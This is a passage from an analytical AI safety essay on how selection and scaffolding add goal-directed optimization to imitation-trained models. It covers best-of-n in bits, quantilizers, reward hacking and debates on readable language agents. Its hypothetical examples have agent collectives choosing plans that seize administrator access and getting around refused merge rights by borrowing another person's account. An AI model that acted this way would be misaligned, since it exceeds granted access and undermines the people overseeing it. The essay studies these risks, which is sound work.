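FunSearch also improved the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. For large n, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, where C is unknown. Mathematicians had shown that C is between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch first raised the lower bound to 2.2184. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, then noticed a symmetry in one of its programs. The team searched only for symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

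The language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned on a large body of code. The researchers didn't change its weights or train it on the cap-set problem. They don't mention any training by reward, but they don't rule out that Codey was tuned that way earlier. FunSearch therefore comes close to showing that pure imitators can produce a superhuman result, but Codey may not have been a pure imitator.

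Experiments in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* suggest which parts mattered. The researchers replaced Codey with StarCoder, an open code model with 15 billion parameters, on a related problem whose solution improves the bound on C. Codey found the best possible solution in two runs and StarCoder in none of its five, but StarCoder still beat the previous bound. Two million samples cost roughly $800 to $1,400. Using random edits instead of a language model worked much worse, and the results stopped improving despite more than 50 million programs.

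Results were also much worse without the evolutionary loop, when the model kept working from the original prompt instead of earlier successes. The model had learned from human programmers how to make plausible changes to code, and the evaluator determined which changes the search built on.

Computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that FunSearch's prompt didn't tell the model what problem it was solving. He also doubts that FunSearch contributed more to mathematics than earlier computer methods, and says that it works only for a very limited class of problems. The first objection makes FunSearch weaker evidence of mathematical understanding, but it is encouraging for the use of imitators, because it suggests that copies don't need to understand a problem very well if the evaluator is good enough.

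The FunSearch result also suggests that much of the system's goal-directed behavior came from the evaluator. FunSearch chose every prompt partly by the size of the cap sets that earlier programs produced. This steered the search toward larger cap sets, even though there was no reason for the model to have that goal.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, applies this approach with more capable models. FunSearch prompted its model with two versions of a short function. In newer evolutionary systems, prompts can also include a task description, the search history and feedback from the evaluator.

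AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, which had further training after pretraining, so its results are weaker evidence about pure imitators than FunSearch's. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides AlphaEvolve and its successors into two groups. AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve leave the model's weights unchanged during the search. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover use reinforcement learning to train the model on the problem it is trying to solve, which is outcome-based training in the strictest sense. They have found new best-known solutions to several mathematical problems.

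Lee and colleagues also found that small open models, with fewer than 9 billion parameters, did much worse in the newer kind of scaffold and often failed to follow the course of the search. The researchers ran OpenEvolve with a much larger model on 371 tasks, then trained small models mainly on the steps that had raised the score. The resulting models, called Finch, scored about 10% better on average across 22 tasks they hadn't trained on. One of them, trained further with reinforcement learning during the search, matched the best known results on two circle-packing problems. The Finch models aren't imitation-trained either, because the scores determined which steps they learned from.

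### When the evaluator is another model

A few lines of code can evaluate a cap set, but for many other tasks the only convenient evaluator is another copy of the model or a related model trained to judge answers.

Brown and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics, using answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to pick the correct answer without knowing the solution, using a majority vote, a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The best result was a correct pick for 40.5% of the problems with 100 attempts and only 41.4% with 10,000.

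The reward model belonged to the same Llama 3 family as the model that wrote the answers, so this is close to having copies judge each other. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are probably better judges. But even a quite accurate judge can fail to pick out rare correct answers. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are correct, and a judge accepts all 10 but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. Only one in eleven of the roughly 110 answers it accepts is correct. Sampling more answers doesn't improve this ratio.

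A second judge whose mistakes were independent of the first's would reject nearly all of the remaining wrong answers, leaving about ten correct answers and one wrong one. But copies of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so a second copy would help much less.

Automatic tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in their set of software bugs had tests that could give different results for the same patch. In the programming contest, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one supposedly correct solution. Proof checkers are much more reliable, but they only work if someone has translated the problem into a formal language, and they will accept a valid proof even if that translation is wrong.

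### Questions without an automatic test

The FunSearch paper says the method works best with a fast evaluator, a score that shows gradual improvement, and a program in which people have isolated the part to change. It gives theorem proving as a poor fit, because a proof checker can reject an incomplete proof without showing how close it is to being right. A scaffold can still sample many complete proofs and check them, but it loses most of the benefit of building on partial successes.

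The 371 tasks that Lee and colleagues collected show where suitable evaluators already exist. Nearly half are competitive programming problems, and most of the rest involve making algorithms faster or better, fitting formulas to data, or finding mathematical constructions. Lee and colleagues took the tasks from existing benchmarks because designing a good evaluator usually takes an expert. *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (Weindel and Heckel, 2025) applies FunSearch to a coding theory problem where a program can check each candidate.

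Many scientific questions have tests that are reliable but slow. If a laboratory needs a month to test each idea and one idea in a thousand works, testing 5,000 ideas would take more than 400 years of laboratory time. The collective can produce the ideas in a day, but to make progress, its copies would again need good enough judgement to reject most of the bad ones before anyone tested them.

Other research is hard to score. A new concept may look useless until people have spent years working with it, and there may be no agreed measure of whether an explanation is good. The bacterial theory of ulcers would have scored badly for decades if the score had been based on the opinion of most doctors.

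Long-term plans are even harder to test, because nobody can try a thousand ten-year strategies for a company and keep the one that worked best. A scaffold could test the plans in a simulation or have a model predict their results, but it would then select the plan with the best predicted result. Whether that plan would also work best in practice depends on how accurate the simulation or model is, and generating more plans doesn't make it more accurate.

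## How much goal-directed optimization selection adds

A scaffold that keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs selects them by their results, and this selection gets stronger as the number of outputs grows. A standard measure of its strength gives some idea of when selection could make a group of imitators dangerous.

### Measuring selection in bits

*Best-of-n* sampling draws n outputs from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose no two outputs have the same score, and let an output's rank u be the share of the model's outputs that score lower. A single random output is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n outputs do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is the factor by which best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an output of rank u. At n = 100, the top output becomes 100 times as likely, and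 only outputs in the top 4.5% become more likely.

The usual measure of the total change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which averages the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the scaffold keeps:

D = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step works because log u averages −1/n for the best of n outputs. Natural logarithms give the answer in units called nats, and dividing by log 2 (about 0.69) converts it to bits.

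| Samples n | Nats | Bits | About as selective as a random pick from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1 in 37 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 1 in 368 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 1 in 368,000 |

One bit of selection is equivalent to discarding the worse half of the outputs and picking at random from the rest. Ten bits can make a one-in-a-thousand outcome nearly certain. Doubling the number of samples adds only about one bit, so going from 5 bits to 18 takes roughly ten thousand times as many samples.

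Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, which adds 1 bit however large n is. A pass-or-fail test has a similar cap. If a tenth of all patches pass, keeping one that passes adds at most 3.3 bits. For long texts with distinct scores, the formula is nearly exact because a model almost never writes the same long text twice.

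*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, from the model's outputs to the selected ones, at n − 1 − log n, which is about 94 nats at n = 100. This bound is much larger because best-of-n almost never keeps a low-scoring output. Selection is far better at removing low-scoring outputs than at promoting high-scoring ones, so the risk from selected outputs depends heavily on how the evaluator scores dangerous ones.

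### Quantilizers and a limit on harm

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a deliberately limited optimizer called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, in proportion to how likely the person was to take each action.

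If D(a) is the original probability of action a, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, the expected cost therefore satisfies

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

If people's plans cause $1,000 of damage on average, a 0.1-quantilizer's plans cause at most $10,000 on average. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the damage is or why the utility function left it out. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit average damage in this way.

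Best-of-n has the same kind of limit. It can make an output at most n times as likely, because the scaffold can only keep an output that some copy wrote, and the chance that an output appears at least once in n samples is at most n times its original probability. This bound holds for any evaluator, even one built by an adversary, and for any group of outputs, such as all the harmful ones.

If one plan in a million is harmful, keeping the best of ten raises the chance of choosing a harmful one to at most one in 100,000, which is reassuring. With a million samples, the upper limit on that chance is 1, so it rules nothing out. This is a problem for research because selection adds the most in large searches. FunSearch needed about a million samples per run to have any chance of its best result.

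One critic argued that a quantilizer is almost as powerful as a perfect optimizer limited to sending a very short message. If someone numbered a random list of a few million plans, an optimizer that knew every score could name a plan in the top millionth with about 20 bits, less than three typed letters. The critic concluded that quantilizers fail, because limiting how much an AI can output doesn't make it safe. That conclusion seems too strong for small searches, where the imitator's habits still limit which plans are likely to be on the list. But the argument is a useful warning against assuming that a few bits can't do much damage.

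Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee limiting harm can also fail if actions may have unlimited benefits that the score doesn't measure. Suppose half of people's plans have a large hidden benefit and the other half do an equally large hidden harm. Pure imitation would be harmless on average, but if the harmful plans score higher, a quantilizer would keep mostly those.

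Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores, using recorded human play. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than such agents at the intended task in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, when they copied the top 1% of human attempts, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. So the experiments support quantilizing as a safer choice than full optimization, but give less reason to expect large gains over imitation.

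### A plan that takes more access than it needs

Suppose a collective writes plans for moving a company's records to a new database. Suppose also that one plan in 1,000 gives the collective access it doesn't need, such as administrator rights on every company system, and that these plans always get the highest scores. The scaffold then chooses such a plan whenever at least one of the n copies writes one. The coverage formula gives this a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% at n = 10, 63% at n = 1,000 and over 99% at n = 5,000.

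Each copy still includes the grab in its plans as rarely as the people it imitates do. The change comes entirely from the number of plans and the way the scaffold chooses among them. Small trials could easily miss the problem, since a developer who ran the system 50 times at n = 10 would have only about a 39% chance of seeing even one such plan.

This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that plans that take extra access always score highest. The assumption is somewhat plausible because extra access helps with many tasks. An evaluator that only predicts whether the migration will succeed would not penalise the access itself. But an evaluator that predicts what a careful manager would approve might give the same plan a very low score. Trying to get the access may also make the migration less likely to succeed, for instance if someone has to authorise it and refuses. And ordinary plans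 differ a lot in quality, so a bad plan with extra access could easily score below a good plan without it.

A weaker assumption is that a plan with the grab typically scores as well as the best of ten ordinary plans. It is then ten times as likely to be chosen as any one ordinary plan. Among 999 ordinary plans and one with the grab, the chance of choosing the grab is 10 in 1,009. Alternatively, the evaluator might reject 99% of the plans with a grab but give the highest scores to the ones it misses.

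| Samples n | Always highest | As good as the best of ten | Highest, but 99% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 1% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | over 99.9% |

The middle column levels off because a modest advantage matters less when there are many ordinary plans to beat. But if scores follow a bell curve and the grab adds one standard deviation, the chance keeps rising, to roughly 2% at n = 1,000 and 8% at n = 1,000,000. The last column gives more reason to worry about very large searches. Rejecting 99% of the bad plans only means the scaffold needs 100 times as many samples to reach the same risk.

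Whether a collective's selection is dangerous depends on how well the rare bad plans score compared with the best ordinary ones. Average scores don't show this, and a small test set may contain no bad plans. A developer could measure it more directly by writing some plans that include unneeded access and scoring them with the evaluator.

### Many small selections

The limit of n applies to a single choice. When a scaffold selects repeatedly, the limits multiply. A scaffold that keeps the best of ten proposals at each of six steps uses 60 samples, but it can make a particular six-step sequence up to a million times as likely. MIRI's summary mentions a similar weakness in ordinary quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games.

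Suppose one in ten proposals for the next step slightly widens the collective's access, and these proposals always score highest. People widen their access fairly often, and a single such step is probably harmless. An imitator working alone would take six of these steps in a row in about one in a million projects. If the collective instead picks the highest-scoring of ten proposals at each step, this happens in 7.6% of projects, and if it picks from 50, in 97%.

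Evolutionary loops gain their power in the same way. In the earlier example of a program that needs 20 improvements, each found once in 100 attempts, the loop reaches a result that a single attempt would produce with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. The loop applies about 133 bits of selection using roughly 2,000 samples, whereas keeping the best of 2,000 complete programs would apply only 9.5 bits. The total number of samples can therefore be a poor guide to how much selection a collective has done, which also depends on how many times the scaffold selected and whether each choice built on the last.

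### When higher scores mean worse answers

Heavy selection can still help when the evaluator is imperfect. Suppose each plan's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is then error, so the user should expect the plan to be worse than its score suggests. But its average true quality still rises with more samples, from about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean with ten to about 2.3 with a thousand, so cost is the only reason to stop sampling.

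The result is worse when the evaluator makes large errors about a few unusual outputs. More samples then give the scaffold more chances to find one of those outputs, and the chosen output can get worse as its score improves. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this by treating one reward model as the truth and training others to approximate its judgements. Optimizing too much for an approximate model's score eventually lowered the score from the model treated as the truth.

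*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with a model close to an imitation-trained one, a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia fine-tuned on example answers but never trained on preferences or rewards. The researchers used 12,600 responses to each prompt and scored them with much smaller reward models, some of which had been trained on partly mislabelled comparisons. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as n increased. Because the model that wrote the responses had no reward training, the fall came from selection alone.

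Khalaf and colleagues also derived conditions under which the true score has at most one turning point as n increases. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but it allows the true score to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the score peaks, a developer can find the best n by checking a sample of outputs against a more reliable judge, but such a judge may not exist for plans beyond what people can assess.

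In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), the researchers proved that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold. They also found a limit that applies to any method of selection. Let ε² be the evaluator's average squared error on the model's ordinary outputs, and let C measure how much more likely the desired outputs must become. In the worst case, the loss in true quality compared with the desired outputs is at least

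¼ · √(C · ε²).

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the evaluator's typical error is 0.01. If the desired answer appears once in 10,000 outputs, C is 10,000 and the worst-case loss is at least 0.25. The loss can be this large because an evaluator can be accurate on nearly everything a model writes but badly wrong about the rare outputs that a large search is meant to find. A particular evaluator may do much better than this worst case.

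The decline can be large in practice. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model trained further after pretraining. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

Penalising unusual answers reduced the decline. A small network, trained on typical answers, predicted the reward model's internal representation of each answer. When the prediction was poor, the answer was probably unlike those on which the reward model was reliable, so the scaffold lowered its score. On school mathematics, this gave 81.1% with 512 samples. On hard reasoning, ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error worked best, at 22.1%.

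Selecting typical answers is promising for tasks where a good answer looks like other answers. It may be less useful for research, because a correct new idea can look as unusual as an answer that exploits the evaluator. Voting is a similar method and has similar difficulty with rare discoveries.

Evolutionary search has produced some of the strangest examples. Carey describes simulated creatures, selected for walking speed, that grew large legs and fell over. Others moved by exploiting errors in how the simulator calculated collisions. The mutations in these experiments didn't come from language models, so they didn't resemble human ideas. An imitation-trained model would probably propose such tricks less often, but once a selection loop finds one, it can keep improving it.

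Some evaluator failures are easy to notice. Lee and colleagues collected records of about 173,000 search steps and removed the 3.7% that had problems such as missing scores, timeouts or evaluator crashes. A program that exploits an evaluator without causing an error is harder to find, because its record looks like that of a real improvement.

### Proofs, plans and scaffolds

The same number of bits of selection can be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the scaffold selects. If a collective writes a million proofs and keeps one that a reliable checker accepts, it has found a correct proof. The checker examines every step, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't give the collective access to anything. The main risk is still that the theorem was translated incorrectly into the checker's formal language.

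A program is less contained, because someone will run it. A patch may pass every test and still have a security hole. But developers can inspect the code and run it in isolation before they use it.

A plan is harder to check because the evaluator can only predict what will happen when someone carries it out. If the plan includes gaining access, then once the collective has acted, it may be too late to correct a wrong prediction.

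| What the scaffold selects | What an evaluator's mistake can do | Chosen because of its outcome? | Does the choice persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formally checked proof | Let through a proof of the wrong statement | Yes, a measured one | Only if someone saves it for later copies |
| A plan that the collective carries out | Cause harm during the task | Yes, a predicted one | Not by itself, but any access gained may remain |
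| A scaffold | Affect every later task | Yes, measured on earlier tasks | Yes, in the scaffold |

All three add goal-directed optimization by the first test. The second test separates them better, though plans are hard to classify under it. The collective's weights, memory and scaffold may be unchanged after it carries out a plan, but an administrator account it gained in the process still affects what it can do next.

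### Searching for a better scaffold

Trying 200 scaffolds and keeping the best adds at most 6.2 bits of selection, which is less than trying 1,000 patches. But one scaffold can change the behaviour of every copy in it. Suppose 1% of candidate scaffolds tell the copies to obtain administrator access at the start of each job, and these always score highest. The best of 200 then has an 87% chance of including the instruction, and if it does, every job will begin with that instruction. Selection makes any given scaffold at most 200 times as likely to be used, but it can increase how often the copies seek access by much more than that.

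Cotton-Barratt warns against intensive searches of this kind. He thinks it is probably fine to test scaffolds automatically on a wide variety of tasks, because such a search is unlikely to favour agency towards one end. He is more worried about a long automated search on one fixed task or cluster of tasks. The resulting scaffold might pursue those tasks in a way that doesn't appear in the messages between its parts. That would undermine readability, which is his reason for preferring agency in scaffolds.

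*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically designs a scaffold for one domain, such as software engineering, starting from minimal instructions. The system therefore works on something like a fixed cluster of tasks.

1. The developer splits the domain's tasks into a development set and a test set.
2. An agent with the current scaffold attempts a batch of development tasks, and a verifier scores the results.
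3. A second agent reads the records, looks for reasons why each attempt succeeded or failed, and proposes changes with a justification for each.
4. It combines these proposals into general changes to the scaffold's prompts, procedures, tools or memory, and the process repeats.

Hao and colleagues report that the resulting scaffolds beat human-designed ones in thirteen settings across four domains. Their main comparison used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model with outcome-based training. They contrast their approach with earlier systems that choose changes based mainly on final scores. Designing a single agent with one of those systems cost about $500, using only 20 sample tasks.

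The reported changes are mostly mundane. In software tasks, agents often committed their edits too early, so the evaluation received an empty patch. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than two percentage points. For data analysis, a useful new rule was to test a statistical model on data it hadn't trained on. A human engineer might have made either change, and neither makes the agent noticeably more ambitious.

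*ReCreate* passes both tests for adding lasting optimization, since the second agent's proposed changes depend on the verifier's results and stay in the scaffold. But this is a milder form of selection than keeping the best of thousands of scaffolds. In the published algorithm, the second agent predicts which changes will help, and the system adopts them without checking that the new scaffold scores higher. Each change also comes with a written reason, which makes it easier for a person to review.

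Readable changes can still have effects that nobody intended. One rule might tell the agent not to stop until the verifier passes its work, and another to look for an alternative when a tool is unavailable. An agent that follows both may start working around deliberate restrictions, even though each rule sounds like good advice. The test set might not reveal this, because its tasks come from the same domain and use the same kind of verifier. A rule that exploits a weakness in the verifier would probably do well on both sets.

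Using a wider variety of tasks, as Cotton-Barratt suggests, should make it harder for a search to produce a scaffold devoted to one of them. It may do less to prevent instrumental steps such as seeking access, which are useful for most tasks. Compared with a search on any single task, a search across many could more consistently favour scaffolds that seek access, unless the evaluator penalises unneeded access.

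## Managers and planners that carry an explicit goal

A search over scaffolds may favour ones that seek access, even if no one intends it. But many developers deliberately put a goal into the scaffold. They write the goal in a prompt, ask a model for a plan and have software carry out the plan. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs that became popular in 2023, both worked this way.

### One cycle of planning

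In the earlier example of fixing ten thousand bugs, the developer uses copies of an imitation-trained model as both manager and workers, and writes one sentence in a file: "Fix every open bug by the end of June." The scaffold then repeats four steps.

1. It builds a prompt from the goal, the list of open bugs and the heading "Project plan, by the head of engineering". A copy writes the text that would probably follow, which is a plan.
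2. It splits the plan into subtasks and gives each one to another copy. Some copies write patches. Others write emails or commands, which the scaffold sends or runs.
3. It checks the results, using the test suite for patches and the replies for emails.
4. It adds a summary of the results to the file and asks for a revised plan.

The copy that writes the plan only predicts a document, but it has learned instrumental steps from human plans. Heads of engineering write lines such as "get more test servers" and "ask for the right to merge patches without review" because those things help with most projects, and a good predictor writes such lines about as often as they do.

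The scaffold then acts on these lines. It assigns one copy to ask the platform team for merge rights, and that copy writes a polite request. If the team refuses, the next summary records that 3,000 finished patches are waiting for review, and the next copy writes what a head of engineering would do about it. Most heads of engineering would appeal to a director or find more reviewers, but a few would borrow the account of a colleague who already has the rights. The collective looks for another way to reach its goal because every failure goes into the prompt for the next plan. The court in the discursive dilemma wouldn't look for another way to collect the money if an appeal overturned its ruling.

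This is goal-directed optimization by the first test, because the next plan changes if the reply changes from a refusal to an approval. The result of the second test is mixed. The model's weights stay the same, but the collective keeps any merge rights it has gained, and later copies can read the file if the developer keeps it.

A collective can end up doing this even if its model isn't unusually ruthless. If 2% of the plans that people write after a refusal propose some improper way round it, and a long project meets 100 refusals, the chance of at least one such proposal is 87%. A human manager with the same habits would have the same chance, so on a single project the collective may be no worse than the people it imitates. However, a company could run a thousand of these projects at once with nobody reading the plans. The model will also probably predict more improper steps once the project's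 record contains one, such as borrowing an account, because the most likely author of that record is someone who does such things.

### The case for goals that people can read

Some researchers think this kind of agency is the safest available. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argues for agents whose parts solve tasks that people understand and exchange messages that people can read. His example, AutoGPT, pursues a goal by taking steps that a person who understood the goal would each rate highly, so the model's prediction of human judgement shapes every step. He thought even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people would consider unacceptable. The developer also doesn't have to turn the goal into a number, which removes one common cause of reward hacking.

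Christiano adds that better scaffolds let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models. He expects weaker models to be less prone to *deceptive alignment*, where a model behaves well in training because doing so serves another aim it has. Cotton-Barratt prefers agency in scaffolds for similar reasons, and points out that people can edit the written goals as well as read them.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed the argument further in a 2023 essay. They define a *language agent* as a language model combined with files that list the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. Software determines how the model uses each file. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident begins with a written backstory and records events in a "memory stream". A model scores the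 memories by importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by the evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

Park's team used gpt-3.5-turbo, which wasn't a pure imitator because OpenAI had tuned it on human preferences. But the team didn't train it to win elections. The written goal and daily planning were enough to produce a campaign.

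Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that language agents avoid or reduce three problems.

- *Misspecified rewards.* Researchers once trained a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. A developer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model knows that flipping the brick doesn't count.
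- *Goals that generalise wrongly.* Agents trained to open chests with keys, in places where keys were scarce, went on collecting keys when they had more than enough. A language agent can work out that a spare key is useless.
- *Opaque reasons.* People can find out what a language agent wants, and why it chose a plan, by reading its files.

The second claim covers only some instrumental steps. A trained agent may come to value keys, or power, for their own sake, and a written goal makes this less likely. But an agent that reasons well about means and ends will still collect every key it needs. In the bug-fixing example, the collective seeks merge rights because they would help it finish by June, though it has no lasting desire for them. This is the reasoning that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want an agent to have.

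One suggestion is to add written constraints such as "Do not harm humans". These probably help, because most people who write a rule at the top of a plan try to follow it. But to an imitation-trained model, a constraint is more text that affects what comes next. People also write about managers who break their own company's rules, and a long record of missed deadlines might make the model more likely to continue the text that way. A developer who wants a firm limit on merge rights would do better to configure the code repository so that the scaffold can't obtain them.

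Christiano's safeguard has a similar gap. A person who understood the goal would object to borrowing a colleague's account, but would probably approve of asking for merge rights, more servers and a larger budget. If the model approves whatever people would approve, the collective can acquire a lot of access and resources through ordinary requests. One commenter on Christiano's post also worried about using a second model to approve actions. If the scaffold keeps proposing actions until one passes, it may select actions that the second model approves by mistake, as best-of-n sampling can.

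### How much could readability reduce the risk?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify their claim, starting from estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. They use four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones and on the arrival of human-level AI.

| Proposition | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
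| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Elsewhere in the essay they say that language agents should lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. Their two calculations lower it by factors of about 200 and 5, so the result depends heavily on what they mean by a "very substantial" reduction. They offer the figures as illustrations, which include their guess that developers will mostly build language agents. They acknowledge that poor performance on tasks requiring practice or experiment would push investment towards reinforcement learning.

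They consider the objection that a future model could develop its own goals and write plans that secretly promote them. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and that its weights don't change while the agent runs. The model could therefore pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

This reply works quite well for an imitation-trained model with fixed weights, since there is little reason to expect it to have such goals. It is weaker for a very capable model, which could probably infer from a prompt full of tool results and subtasks that it was part of an agent. People can also read a public note without understanding its purpose. If developers later train the model on the agent's records, its weights are no longer fixed.

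A model's written reasoning also may not give its real reasons. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer because the prompt hinted at it, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a language agent's prompts wouldn't contain such hints, and that GPT-4 did not make these errors when they tried similar prompts. But a planning prompt nearly always contains the previous plan, which is itself a hint. A copy that reviews progress may justify continuing with that plan, as human managers often do. Compared with a single chain of thought, having separate copies answer subquestions seems to make the written reasoning more faithful but the answers somewhat less accurate.

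### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that splitting tasks into readable steps wouldn't last. He said that AutoGPT didn't work, and that he knew of almost no task where splitting up the work did better than a good prompt. He expected developers to train agents *end to end*, which means running a whole agent on complicated tasks and adjusting the model to improve the final result. Such training doesn't reward the model for keeping its planning in steps that people can follow. Habryka thought end-to-end training was the fastest route to capable agents and among the worst for alignment. He argued that the preference tuning of 2023 was already pushing models to plan internally because it favoured short answers.

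Christiano replied that language models did useful work by copying human reasoning and tool use. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning and its answers with tools would keep growing. He guessed that end-to-end optimization would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than those from preference tuning. He gave a 50% chance that splitting work among copies with separate contexts would clearly help by about as much as chain of thought does. He also predicted that models trained end to end would still reason in steps that were at least superficially understandable.

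Another commenter gave Voyager as an example of a scaffold that worked. Voyager plays Minecraft by having a model write code for the game, and it did much better than AutoGPT. It did worse when parts of the scaffold were removed. Habryka agreed it was a good example, but suspected that people built elaborate scaffolds mainly because they had no access to the model's training. He thought a company such as OpenAI would use a lot of reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold.

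Habryka was right about end-to-end training, and Christiano's guess that it would matter only marginally now looks wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that developers mainly scaled up pretraining until 2023. In 2024, they began to focus on scaling up reinforcement learning that trains models to produce chains of thought. By 2026, reinforcement learning may have reached a similar scale to pretraining, and it probably accounts for much of the difference between the leading models.

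His prediction about written reasoning has been more accurate. The new training made models reason at much greater length, mostly in words people can still read. Supporters of readable reasoning point out that language models remain poor at combining several facts without writing down the intermediate steps. The billion-parameter model that Abreu and colleagues trained had the same weakness. Sceptics reply that models can already answer many moderately hard questions with no visible reasoning, and that strange passages have appeared in the chains of thought of DeepSeek's models. Both sides could be right if models do easy reasoning internally and need to write only when a problem is near the limit of their ability. Someone monitoring the written reasoning would then see the hardest reasoning but could miss a simple decision to take a shortcut.

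| Forecast in 2023 | Made by | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training will make a big difference | Habryka | Correct |
| End-to-end training will add little | Christiano | Wrong |
| Written reasoning will help more and more | Christiano | Mostly correct |
| Trained models will still use understandable steps | Christiano | Mostly correct so far |
| Written reasoning will become less faithful | Habryka | Disputed |
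| Splitting work among copies will help about as much as written reasoning (50% chance) | Christiano | True for some tasks, false for others |

Splitting the work helped a small model at competition mathematics, for instance, but made agents much worse at planning in Minecraft.

These results show that developers had a strong incentive to build something other than readable agents made from imitators, but not that such agents are unsafe. The essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI described its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, expresses concern that companies were using reinforcement learning to increase ability. Its author had hoped that they would keep to pure language modelling, with some further training for helpfulness.

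Christiano also argued that neglecting scaffolds could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on scaffolds, a small extra investment might later make existing models much more capable all at once. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better scaffolds would slow later progress by half a day, because the easy improvements would already have been made. He thought a day with very powerful systems was worth about twice as much for safety work as a day in 2023, so the two effects would roughly cancel. One commenter objected that developers who practised building scaffolds early would also make better use of stronger models later.

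### Rewarding a manager for approval or for results

Another commenter on Christiano's post asked why developers couldn't keep using decomposition with models that only imitate. Christiano expected the results to be uncompetitive. He preferred what he called *process-based* reinforcement learning, which rewards an action based on an overseer's judgement of it rather than on its outcome. He thought this was about as risky as imitation and could be more capable.

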